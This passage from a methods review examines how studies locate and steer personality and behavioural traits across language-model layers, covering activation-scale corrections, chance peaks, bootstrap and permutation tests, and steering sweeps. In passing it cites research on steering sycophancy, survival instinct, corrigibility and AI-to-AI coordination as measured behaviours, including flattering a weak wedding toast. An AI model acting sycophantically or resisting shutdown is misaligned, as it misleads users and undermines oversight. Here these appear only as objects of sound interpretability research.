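Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change this score. A score of 0 means that the groups overlap, and 1 is the maximum. The Calinski-Harabasz score divides the squared separation between groups by the squared scatter within them, and the Davies-Bouldin score divides the scatter by the separation, so rescaling doesn't change them either.

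The table shows how much the Big Five results in Llama 3 depend on the choice of measure. The last column, the square root of the growth in the Calinski-Harabasz score, estimates how much the distance grew relative to the scatter within groups.

| Trait | Distance: layer 1 → 31 | Growth in distance | Silhouette: layer 1 → 31 | Growth relative to scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.403 → 27.57 | 68-fold | 0.500 → 0.792 | 3.1-fold |
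| Conscientiousness | 0.370 → 27.47 | 74-fold | 0.635 → 0.813 | 2.4-fold |
| Extraversion | 0.382 → 27.47 | 72-fold | 0.578 → 0.788 | 2.5-fold |
| Neuroticism | 0.378 → 27.22 | 72-fold | 0.584 → 0.796 | 2.3-fold |
| Openness | 0.414 → 27.60 | 67-fold | 0.602 → 0.795 | 2.5-fold |

The distance between the agreeableness groups grew 68-fold, but the scatter within each group also grew about 22-fold, so separation relative to scatter improved only about threefold. Silhouette scores show a similar improvement. An example with a score of 0.500 is twice as far from the other group as from its own, and one with a score of 0.792 is almost five times as far. Llama 3 therefore separates the groups better at layer 31 than at layer 1, but most of the increase in distance probably reflects the growth of the activations.

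The distances also vary little between personas. At layer 31 of Llama 3, all 14 lie between 26.80 and 28.17, although the personas range from neuroticism to opposition to immigration. We would expect this if the distance mainly reflected the scale of the layer's activations. It also gives no sign that the personas sit at different depths.

In Mistral, the distance for agreeableness rises from 0.110 to 5.403 between layers 1 and 31, while the silhouette score falls from 0.370 to 0.251. The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores both get worse for all 14 personas. The Calinski-Harabasz score rises for nine, falls for four and stays the same for one. Two of the three scale-free measures are therefore better at layer 1 than at layer 31, so the evidence that personas separate best near the top of Mistral comes largely from distance.

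Outliers can also inflate distances, and probably do in Granite. At layer 31, nine personas have distances between 16 and 19, but the other five range from 2,074 to 27,948. A real hundredfold difference between personas is less likely. One of the five is openness, which would raise the Big Five average to about 429, even though the other four traits are below 19. The same five personas have silhouette scores between 0.991 and 0.996, so a scale-free score does not protect against outliers.

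Principal component analysis creates the same problem here as in the *DPN-LE* plots. A higher silhouette at layer 31 could mean only that the trait has become one of the largest sources of variation there. Without rescaling, a coordinate with very large values can also dominate the directions the analysis keeps. In this study, those directions accounted for 66% to 90% of the variance, depending on the persona.

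Cintas and colleagues' second method provides better evidence for a real difference between layers in Llama 3. It ranks each coordinate's value for a test statement against its values for non-matching statements, then searches for the most unusual coordinates and statements. Because it uses ranks, a layer's overall scale doesn't affect the result. At layer 1, 51% of the statements it selected for agreeableness matched the trait, and it found 25% of all matching statements. At layer 31, both figures were above 99%. The results for conscientiousness and openness also improved greatly. But this comparison covers only layers 1 and 31, so it does not show that the final third of the layers is better than the middle.

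Activation scale may also partly explain why these results disagree with the early plateau in *Psychological Concept Neurons*. That study scored its probes by accuracy, which does not grow with the norm, while Cintas and colleagues measured distances, which do.

### What each correction discards

Researchers can correct for scale by changing the activations, the score or the penalty. These corrections solve different problems, and some discard information that could matter.

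| Correction | What it removes | What it discards or leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each layer by its root-mean-square size | Differences in overall scale between layers | Leaves outlier dimensions and the shape of the spread |
| Standardise each coordinate at each layer | Differences in scale, the shared component and the dominance of outlier dimensions | Discards the relative sizes of coordinates |
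| Scale every vector to unit length | Differences in norm between layers and between examples | Discards the norm and leaves the shared component |
| Use a scale-free score | The effect of scale on the score itself | Leaves any effect of scale on how the probe was trained |
| Tune the penalty at each layer | The weakening of a fixed penalty | Adds noise from tuning and allows capacity to vary by layer |

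Dividing by the root-mean-square size is the mildest change, but a single outlier dimension can distort it. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, one coordinate accounts for 71% of the squared length. Dividing would therefore shrink the other 4,095 coordinates, along with any trait signal in them, to about half the size they would have without the outlier.

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation. This prevents an outlier dimension from dominating, but it also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. Both statistics have to come from the training examples alone, or information about the test set can leak into the probe. Standardising also changes the difference-of-means direction, so researchers have to convert it back to the original units before steering with it.

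Unit-length vectors discard the norm entirely, which would be a mistake if the norm carried information about the trait. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by training three probes on the same examples: one on the raw activations, one on the unit-length vectors and one on the norm alone. They used four data sets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. These are their results for sentiment in film reviews:

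| Model | Raw activations | Unit-length vectors | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 87.3% | 86.9% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.2% | 91.0% | 52.4% |

Scaling activations to unit length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and data set. The norm alone gave accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result held even in Gemma, where norms varied much more between prompts than in the other models. Personality traits may behave in the same way, but this experiment did not include any. A trait study could easily repeat the comparison between raw activations, unit-length activations and norms alone.

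Scale-free scores need no change to the activations. Besides AUROC and the silhouette score, researchers can use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. *DPN-LE* calculates it from feed-forward activations to compare samples high and low in a trait. Multiplying the activations by s multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation by s, so d does not change. But a scale-free score cannot correct a probe trained with an unsuitable penalty.

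Tuning the penalty at each layer solves that problem only if the range of penalties tried is wide enough. Tikhomirova and Wulff's tenfold range could compensate for only about a 3.2-fold change in norm if the activations were not rescaled first. An eightfold change in norm needs a 64-fold range, plus room on either side for differences between traits. Standardising the activations first reduces the range needed, so it helps to use both corrections.

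Correcting for activation size can also shrink an apparent effect without removing it. Reblitz-Richardson compared three copies of OLMo-2 1B after further training on different texts. The copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated the least noise, but its activations were also about 10% smaller. Rescaling removed about two-thirds of the gap. The remaining difference from the copy trained on moral stories had a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91, which only just excludes zero.

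Raw scale is still the right choice for some questions. The absolute size of a layer's activations helps determine how much rounding error the layer can tolerate and how strongly researchers should steer there.

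## From a curve to a peak: chance maxima, plateaus and a fair comparison of traits

Even with comparable activations and well-tuned probes, researchers have to turn a curve of scores into a statement about depth, and most do this by naming a best layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes this choice as often ad hoc, with many studies trying a range of layers and reporting the one that scores best. Reporting the best-scoring layer can make traits look different when their true profiles are identical.

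### The highest of 32 scores

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe's true accuracy is 0.95 at every one of them. With 180 test examples, each measured score has a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 180) ≈ 0.016

If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 32 scores will average about 0.98, roughly two standard errors too high. The flat profile therefore appears to have a peak, which can fall at any layer.

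Now suppose five traits all have this flat profile, each with its own test examples. If researchers break ties at random, the chance that the five traits have five different best layers is

(31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / 32⁴ ≈ 0.72

The best layers for any two of the traits would be six or more apart 69% of the time, and almost 11 apart on average. In about a third of such profiles, at least two layers tie for the top score, and software that returns the first maximum will report the earliest of them, which biases the reported peak towards earlier layers.

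In a real model, probe errors are correlated across layers. All the probes classify the same test examples, and neighbouring layers hold nearly the same vectors, so many probes misclassify the same hard examples. This correlation lowers the chance maximum. If the errors at every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the highest score would average about 0.965.

Correlation between layers' errors does much less to bring the traits' best layers together. Errors common to all layers raise or lower the whole curve, so they cannot affect which layer scores highest. Errors common to nearby layers smooth a jagged curve into broad bumps, but the bumps can still appear anywhere. The figure of 72% holds as long as each layer is about equally likely to score highest. A smooth bump may be more misleading than a spike, because it looks like a trend.

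Taking the maximum also biases comparisons with text-only baselines in the probes' favour. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines. Even with no signal in the activations, the probe would score slightly higher on average, so Kazei warns against reading much into leads of a couple of percentage points.

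Ordinary confidence intervals do not correct for this selection. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, computed an interval for each layer using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases with replacement. It cautions that these intervals ignore the choice of the best layer among many. The test set was also so unbalanced that 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained only one class, leaving balanced accuracy undefined. Choosing a layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes the upward bias in the score, though the chosen layer may still have scored best by chance.

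### Plateaus and tolerance bands

Reporting every layer that scores close to the maximum shows how uncertain the best layer is. Kazei did this for Qwen3 1.7B, counting the layers within one standard deviation of the top score, with the standard deviation calculated across five divisions of the data.

| What the probe predicts | Examples | Best layer (of 28) | Accuracy | Layers within one standard deviation |
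|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question concerns events after the training cutoff | 784 | 13 | 0.982 ± 0.005 | 10–20 |
| Answer will be correct | 784 | 18 | 0.824 ± 0.031 | 10–28 |
| Model will refuse rather than answer wrongly | 549 | 28 | 0.894 ± 0.019 | 16–28 |
| Answer will be correct (obscure questions only) | 153 | 7 | 0.805 ± 0.063 | 1–28 |

The best layers suggest four different depths, but the ranges overlap heavily. For obscure questions the range covers the whole network, and Kazei says that singling out layer 7 is not a meaningful claim about depth. A text-only classifier did better on that task, at 0.830. The refusal curve rises steadily towards the top of the network, but its last point is not quite comparable with the others because the vectors recorded for layer 28 had already passed through the model's final normalisation.

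Researchers choose the width of such a band. In the flat example with independent errors, a band of one standard error below the top score would include only about five of the 32 equally good layers, because the top score is too high by chance. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8 between layers, the band would include about 18. A tolerance band can therefore miss layers that are just as good, and it does not test whether two traits differ.

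*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selected layer 19 of 32 as the best for detecting sycophancy, with an AUROC of 0.940. In 29% of the negative examples, the model agreed with a user who was right, so the probe had to combine the reply's stance with the truth of the user's claim. The study suggests that this combination may take more layers to represent, which would explain the depth of the best layer.

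The suggestion is plausible, but other data produced a nearly flat profile. Bohacek and colleagues probed 11 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, from layer 5 to layer 29, and accuracy stayed between 0.945 and 0.973. Accuracy peaked at layers 13 and 15, only 0.020 above layer 5, where the standard deviation across folds was 0.027. The two studies used different examples, so both results may be right. If the suggested reason is correct, the best layer should move earlier when researchers remove the genuine agreements, and its depth would then depend partly on the negative examples.

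Long plateaus also make certain conclusions more likely. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, accuracy on Big Five questionnaire items was high from a relative depth of 0.2 to the end. A chance peak on this plateau would lie at 0.6 on average, and a researcher could easily describe it as "middle to late layers". The same applies to Ju and colleagues' probes, which reached their maximum possible score by the middle layers.

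For monitoring, the exact peak layer often matters little. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a layer in advance, at a relative depth of about 0.44 in each of three models. Probes at that layer had an AUROC within 0.006 of the best layer's for all three concepts they studied. The maximum gap was the same when they chose each layer's probe direction on one held-out set and scored it on another.

### Centre of mass and the choice of baseline

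The centre of mass does not depend on the single highest-scoring layer, but it can be just as misleading. A flat curve has its centre exactly halfway through the network even when the probe scores at chance at every layer, so a centre in the middle layers can occur without any signal.

Subtracting a baseline from every score leaves the best layer unchanged, but it can move the centre of mass a long way. Suppose two traits both have an accuracy of 0.90 at most layers, but trait A rises to 0.95 at layers 4–11 and trait B at layers 20–27.

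| Baseline subtracted | Centre of A | Centre of B | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.39 | 15.61 | 0.22 |
| Chance (0.50) | 15.26 | 15.74 | 0.48 |
| Text-only classifier (0.85) | 13.90 | 17.10 | 3.20 |
| Lowest layer's score (0.90) | 7.50 | 23.50 | 16.00 |

The gap between the same two curves ranges from a fifth of a layer to half the network, depending on the method. Diera and Scherp weighted layers by raw accuracy, as in the first row. Tikhomirova and Wulff first subtracted the lowest layer's score, as in the last row, and this subtraction makes real differences much easier to see.

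If the true profile is flat, however, subtracting the lowest score leaves only noise. In the example with 180 test examples and independent errors, the standard error of the centre rises from 0.03 layers to about 0.8. It reaches about 2.3 if the errors move together in blocks of four layers. More test data does not help with a flat profile, because the noise and the remaining scores shrink by the same factor.

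De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, note that a single centre matches the peak only if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped. A profile with one hump near the input and another near the output has its centre in the dip between them. Researchers should choose the baseline before seeing the curves, then check whether the conclusion holds with a different one.

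### A test of layer specificity

To find out whether two traits differ in depth, researchers need to keep everything except the trait as similar as possible:

- Both data sets should have the same number of examples, format and mix of lengths, and the probes should read the same token position.
- The researchers should standardise the activations at each layer and tune the probe's penalty there.
- Each trait needs a control task and a text-only baseline. Because neither may vary by layer, it also needs a profile for a surface feature such as vocabulary.
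- The researchers should repeat the random split into training and test data many times, keeping related texts on the same side.

They can then calculate the difference between the two centres of mass,

D = C(B) − C(A)

and use a bootstrap to find its uncertainty. Each resample draws test texts with replacement, keeps each text's results at all layers together, and produces a new value of D. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. If several texts come from one fictional character or one question, the resampling should draw whole characters or questions. Keeping the probes fixed leaves out the noise from training, so the researchers should also check how much D changes across splits.

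The interval has to be for the difference, D, rather than for each trait separately, because two traits' intervals can overlap even when the interval for D excludes zero.

A permutation test shows how large D would be if the trait names were arbitrary:

1. Make one row per test text, recording whether the probe was right at each layer.
2. Pool the rows for both traits and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
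3. Calculate D for these groups, and repeat 10,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled D is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Keeping each row whole preserves the correlation between layers. The test assumes that the two traits are about equally easy to read, since otherwise the shuffling mixes strong and weak curves. The bootstrap is less sensitive to this problem because multiplying all of a trait's above-chance scores by the same number does not move its centre.

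### Two traits with peaks six layers apart

The accuracies below are invented for a 32-layer model measured at every third layer, with 200 test texts per trait. The two agreeableness columns show alternative outcomes of the same study.

| Layer | Extraversion | Agreeableness, outcome 1 | Agreeableness, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
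| 10 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 13 | **0.97** | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.96 | **0.97** | **0.97** |
| 22 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 31 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Centre, chance subtracted | 17.6 | 17.7 | 20.4 |

In both outcomes, extraversion peaks at layer 13 and agreeableness at layer 19, so a study that reported only each trait's best layer would show the same six-layer gap.

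Outcome 1 gives no good evidence that the traits differ in depth. The centres differ by 0.13 layers, and if the errors at different layers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, which includes zero. The peak score for extraversion is only one percentage point higher than its score at layer 19, a difference of two texts out of 200.

In outcome 2, agreeableness is much harder to read in the early layers. The centres differ by 2.8 layers, with an interval of about 2.1 to 3.5. The evidence comes almost entirely from the rise between layers 4 and 13, where the curves are up to 30 points apart, rather than from the peaks. The difference between the curves is real, but it may not reflect a difference between the traits.

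### Why each trait needs a second data set

If a study has one data set per trait, any effect of the data set looks like an effect of the trait. In the earlier decomposition of scores, c(t, l) measured how well layer l suits trait t. Let e(d, l) be how well the layer suits data set d, with its particular topics and style. The study can then observe only the sum

c(t, l) + e(d, l)

because trait and data set always change together. Adding examples to the same data set narrows the interval around this sum without separating its parts. Matching length and format removes some causes of e, but only those the researchers thought of. This is why a second data set matters more than any other part of the test.

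The effect of the data set can be large. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probed three compressed models for one property, whether an answer or statement was true, on four data sets. These were the best layers for a linear probe:

| Data set | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
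| TruthfulQA | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| HaluEval | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| FEVER | 17 | 14 | 20 |
| Synthetic statements | 32 | 18 | 17 |

If these data sets had been named after four traits, the Llama column would have looked like strong evidence that traits sit at particular layers. The best layer of 32 came from the synthetic statements, where several late layers reached an AUROC of 1.000, and Aiersilan notes that such a plateau makes the best layer arbitrary. Much of the remaining variation could be noise, since only 80 of the 400 examples in each data set were used for testing. The order of the data sets also differs between models, with FEVER having the latest best layer of the three natural data sets in Llama and the earliest in Mistral.

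Different data sets sometimes give similar results. De Vries and colleagues studied parts of speech and grammatical dependencies using two Dutch collections from different genres, and for each task the two collections gave mostly the same curve of mixing weights over layers. However, those collections had equivalent annotations, whereas two data sets for agreeableness may be based on different definitions, such as one that emphasises kindness and another that emphasises compliance.

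Suppose that the study in outcome 2 adds a second data set for each trait, from a different source and in a different style. Its results could go either way:

| | Extraversion: first set, second set | Agreeableness: first set, second set | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets agree | 17.6, 17.9 | 20.4, 20.8 | 2.85 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| Data sets disagree | 17.6, 19.9 | 20.4, 18.1 | 0.5 | −6.5 to 7.5 |

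These intervals treat each data set's centre as one observation. In the second row, the apparent difference of 2.8 layers came from the choice of data sets, and the interval is now far too wide to support any claim about the traits.

Two data sets per trait are enough to expose such a failure. A permutation test can check whether data sets for the same trait have more similar centres than data sets grouped at random, but it is weak when a study has only two traits with two data sets each. Four data sets can be paired in only three ways, so the p-value cannot fall below one in three. With four data sets per trait, there are 35 ways to split the eight data sets into two equal groups, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. For a study of all five Big Five traits, two data sets per trait are enough, because ten data sets can be paired in 945 ways.

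The comparison should also cover several models. Sadeghi and Becker found a late peak in Llama, at layer 28 of 32, for whether the model could produce a correct answer. The peak was at or near the middle in Qwen3.5 9B (layer 18 of 32) and Gemma 3 12B (layer 24 of 48).

### Intervals and interaction tests in published studies

No study of behavioural traits appears to have reported an interval for the difference in depth between two traits, or a test of the trait-by-layer interaction. Some studies of other properties have reported related intervals. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) gives bootstrap bands at every layer for the profiles of domains including colour, taste and emotion, but not for the differences between profiles. Diera and Scherp calculated intervals for the best layer of each word relation and found them broad, with synonyms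 the least stable.

The closest example to a full test concerns invented references. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained probes on the 64-layer Qwen2.5 32B to detect errors in five parts of a citation. They calculated a bootstrap interval for each best layer:

| Part of the citation | Best layer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 | 2–2 |
| Authors | 46 | 44–46 |
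| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 48 | 46–48 |
| Title | 64 | 62–64 |
| Venue | 4 | 4–48 |

The venue curve was nearly flat, and its interval covered most of the network. Reporting only its best layer would have placed venue errors near the input.

Chen and colleagues also ran a permutation test of whether all five parts share one profile. They calculated the correlation between depth and AUROC for each part and used the variance of the five correlations as their statistic. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a variance as high as the observed one. But they shuffled individual layer-score pairs, which destroys the smoothness of the curves. Five flat profiles with smooth random bumps would also have widely varying correlations with depth, so this test could reject a shared profile too readily. Shuffling whole rows, as described above, would avoid the problem.

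The curves probably differ. The AUROC for authors rose from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, while the AUROC for years fell from 0.830 at layer 2 to 0.790 at layer 62. The cause is harder to establish, because a year is a few digits while a title is a phrase, and the parts always appeared in the same order, so the tokens for the year could carry information from the title and authors before them. The layer analysis also used only one model and one collection of citations, all on computer science topics.

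## Steering layer by layer: where a trait can be changed

Even a well-tested difference between two probing curves would not show that the model uses either trait at the depth where its curve peaks. In a study of sentence inference, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of one such network still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. In experiments with artificial data, probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when it was noise with respect to the task.

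To find out whether a layer matters for behaviour, researchers have to change its activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Steering is the most common way to do this for traits, and a steering sweep repeats the test at every layer.

### How a steering sweep works

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran the sweep that many later studies follow. They used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers made two copies of each question, ending in the letter of one answer or the other, and recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector for layer l, v(l), is the difference of means between the two sets of activations. They then gave the model new questions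 and added the vector to the activations at one layer, at every token after the prompt:

h(l) → h(l) + α·v(l)

The coefficient α was +1 to strengthen the behaviour and −1 to weaken it. The steering effect at that layer is the difference in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour between the two runs. Repeating this at each layer gives a steering profile.

The study covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards) and coordination with other AI systems. In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering had the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. In the 13B version, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the effects peak at similar layers for all seven behaviours.

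Each profile came from only 50 test questions, and steering hardly changed some behaviours. At layer 13 of the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.45 with the vector subtracted and 0.83 with it added. For the sycophantic answer, it was 0.56 with the vector subtracted, 0.60 with it added and 0.63 without steering. When the effect is that small, a few questions can change which layer looks best.

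### Seven behaviours in four models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied the same method to the same seven behaviours in four models, with 68 to 300 questions per behaviour for choosing the layer. The choice had two stages. Raj first scanned every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1 and noted where the gap was largest. Within a window of nine layers around that point, Raj then tried coefficients from −2 to +2 and selected the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. These are the selected layers, counting from 0:

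| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Mistral 7B (32) | Qwen2.5 7B (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Myopic reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| AI coordination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| Average relative depth | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

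Relative depth varies far more between models than between behaviours. The behaviours' averages over the four models range from 0.47 to 0.50, while the models' averages range from 0.41 to 0.67. In an analysis of variance on the 28 individual depths, the model accounts for 94% of the variation and the behaviour for less than 1%.

However, nearly all of the difference between models comes from Qwen2.5. Among the three 32-layer models, the model accounts for 15% of the variation in the selected layer and the behaviour for 9%. The other 76% is specific to particular combinations of model and behaviour, and includes any random error in picking a layer.

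The order of the behaviours by chosen layer also changes from model to model. Survival instinct has the earliest layer in Llama 2 and the latest in Mistral and Qwen2.5. Sycophancy has the latest in Llama 3.1 but the second earliest in Llama 2. Raj argues from the differences between behaviours within each model that a layer should be chosen for each behaviour separately, but 20 of the 28 choices are the most common layer for their model. The table also has no uncertainty intervals, so layer 16 may be only slightly better than layer 13 for sycophancy in Llama 3.1.

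Raj's controls show that the direction of the vector matters. For each of 109 interventions, Raj tried 20 random directions of the same length and 20 directions from shuffled labels, made by swapping the two examples in each pair with 50% probability. On new questions, the real vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while both kinds of control averaged close to zero. A third control, random directions adjusted to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, also averaged close to zero.

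The shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for random directions in 96% of cases, but exceeded the 97.5th percentile for shuffled-label directions in only 72.5%, and in 53% for Llama 3.1. Individual shuffled directions can therefore have sizeable effects, even though these cancel out on average. They may retain something that random directions lack, such as the difference between answering A and answering B.

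Raj ran these controls only at the selected layers, so they do not test the choice of layer. Some layers may be more sensitive to any disturbance, and detecting that would require steering with random directions at every layer. Raj also chose the layer before measuring any harm to the model's general abilities. A layer with a slightly smaller effect might allow stronger steering before causing such harm, and so be more useful.

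All seven data sets share a format, which is another reason for caution. Each asks for a choice between two answers, the vectors come from the answer letter, and the score is the probability of a letter. If a model turns its judgement into a letter at around layer 13, that layer could be a good place to steer any behaviour tested this way. Raj also tested the chosen layers and coefficients on free text, which a language model scored from 0 to 4. Sycophancy rose as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with both positive and negative steering. A layer that works for choosing letters may therefore work poorly for free text, at least for some behaviours.

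### Relative strength

A coefficient of 1 can be a strong intervention at one layer and a weak one at another. Raj measures this with the relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

η(l) = |α|·m(l) / r(l)

where m(l) is the length of the steering vector and r(l) the average length of an activation. Both usually change with depth, and not at the same rate. These numbers are invented:

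| Layer | Vector length | Activation length | Relative strength at α = 1 | α needed for a relative strength of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 13 | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 25 | 6 | 60 | 0.10 | 2 |

If the behaviour responded equally to the same relative strength at all three layers, a sweep at α = 1 would still peak at layer 13, with an effect about four times as large as at layer 5. The peak would come entirely from differences in relative steering strength between the layers.

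Raj's first scan is open to this problem because it uses coefficients of +1 and −1 at every layer. Before the scan, Raj rescales the seven vectors at each layer to their average length, so all seven behaviours receive the same relative strength there. But that strength still varies with depth, in the same way for all seven. If it peaks sharply, it will pull all the behaviours towards the same layers. The scan is therefore biased towards agreement between behaviours, which makes their similar layers weaker evidence that traits share a depth.

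The second stage only partly corrects this, because a layer with half the relative strength can make up the difference at a coefficient of 2 only if the first scan placed it inside the window.

A separate experiment by Raj does hold relative strength constant, at 0.20. It steers one behaviour at each of seven depths and measures the effect on each of the other six behaviours. The average change in probability was about 0.036 near a relative depth of 0.42, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Layers around 0.42 were unusually responsive even at equal relative strength, so differences in strength probably don't fully explain the peak. But the experiment measured side effects, not the effect of each vector on its own behaviour, and the averages pool all four models.

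Sadeghi and Becker also kept relative steering strength constant, but found that truthfulness and sentiment were most steerable at very different depths. However, they measured the two effects differently, and a layer sweep that compares traits needs the same kind of outcome for each as well as the same relative strength.

### Sycophancy in units of spread

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, corrected for scale in another way. They made each steering direction one unit long, then multiplied it by σ(l), the standard deviation of their examples' activations along that direction:

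h(l) → h(l) + α·σ(l)·v̂(l)

A coefficient of 2 therefore moves an activation by two standard deviations along the steering direction at any layer. The size of this shift relative to the activation's length can still vary between layers, because the length includes the large component that all activations at a layer share, while the standard deviation excludes it.

The researchers swept every layer of three models with steering coefficients from −3 to +3. Each test question described a person's opinions and had the model choose between two answers. They excluded settings where steering moved too much probability away from both answers. In a second experiment, they steered every third layer while the models wrote replies to 20 prompts, such as one asking for praise for a weak wedding toast.

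| How the researchers chose the layer | SmolLM3 3B (36 layers) | OLMo 3 7B (32) | Tülu 3 8B (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total shift in the two-answer questions | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Largest shift achieved in both directions | 16 | 26 | 28 |
| Largest effect in free text | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The first and last rows suggest that a peak near the middle remains after correcting for scale. The second row shows how much the best layer depends on the rule for choosing it. In OLMo and Tülu, requiring a good shift in both directions moves the best layer more than a dozen layers deeper, although Yang and colleagues found that steering at these deeper layers transferred poorly to free text.

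They traced the disagreement to the answer letters. Two-thirds of the questions offered "Agree" as answer A and "Disagree" as answer B. At layer 15 of SmolLM3, adding the vector at full strength raised the log-odds of A over B by about 3.5, and subtracting it lowered them by about 3.4, whichever answer was sycophantic. The probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.83 to 0.65 when they added the vector and to 0.57 when they subtracted it. When they steered only the assistant's turn and not the prompt, the effect on the choice of letter almost disappeared, and sycophancy moved slightly in the intended directions. The layer with the largest total shift therefore stood out partly because the vector affected the choice of "Agree" most there.

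Free text avoids this problem, but estimates from only 20 prompts are imprecise. In Tülu, steering raised the sycophancy score by 27.0 points out of 100 at layer 15 and by 20.2 at layer 12, each with a standard error of about 7, so either layer could be the better one. The difference is much clearer in SmolLM3, where steering raised the score by 26.5 points at layer 15 but did not raise it at layer 12. Steering with random directions of the same length at layer 15 changed the average score by 4 points or less in all three models.

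This study covers only sycophancy, so it cannot show whether traits differ in depth, but comparing it with Raj's shows how much one trait's best layer can differ between studies. The best layer for sycophancy was 12 in Yang and colleagues' two-answer test on Tülu 3 8B and 16 in Raj's test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both models are further-trained versions of the same base model, and both studies drew their questions from the same collection. The four-layer gap is as wide as the range across Raj's seven behaviours in Llama 3.1.

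### Steering the Big Five

*PERSONA* compared steering at different layers of Qwen2.5 7B, and layer 20 ranked first for eight of ten trait poles. The scores were based on written responses, so the format of the answer options cannot explain this result. Some of the differences between layers were very large. With the carelessness vector, the average carelessness score out of 100 was 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. The two poles for which layer 20 did not rank first, dependability and calmness, already scored 93.5 and 96.1 without steering, and steering raised neither by more than a point at any layer.

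Raj's layers for the same model, 17 to 19, are close to this. Two studies with different traits and different kinds of output found much the same region of one model, which is good evidence that the region suits steering in general but weaker evidence that the traits share an exact layer. *PERSONA* tested only every fifth layer, so traits with true peaks at 18 and 22 could both have come out at 20. It also used vectors of their natural length with a coefficient of 1 throughout, so the relative strength of the steering varied with depth.

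Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, argue for the opposite approach, a different layer for each trait. Their hybrid method steers at two layers. They choose the first before use, by adding a small amount of the trait's direction at each layer on neutral prompts and picking the layer where this changes the next-token probabilities most. They choose the second as the model runs, picking the layer with the strongest response on the current prompt. The first layer gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

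In Llama 3 8B, the hybrid method separated high and low trait scores by an average of 2.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.47 for the fixed layer alone and 0.98 for the prompt-dependent layer alone. The method works, but the comparison does not show that traits need different layers, because no condition used the same layer for all five traits. The hybrid also intervenes at two layers, while each alternative intervenes at one.

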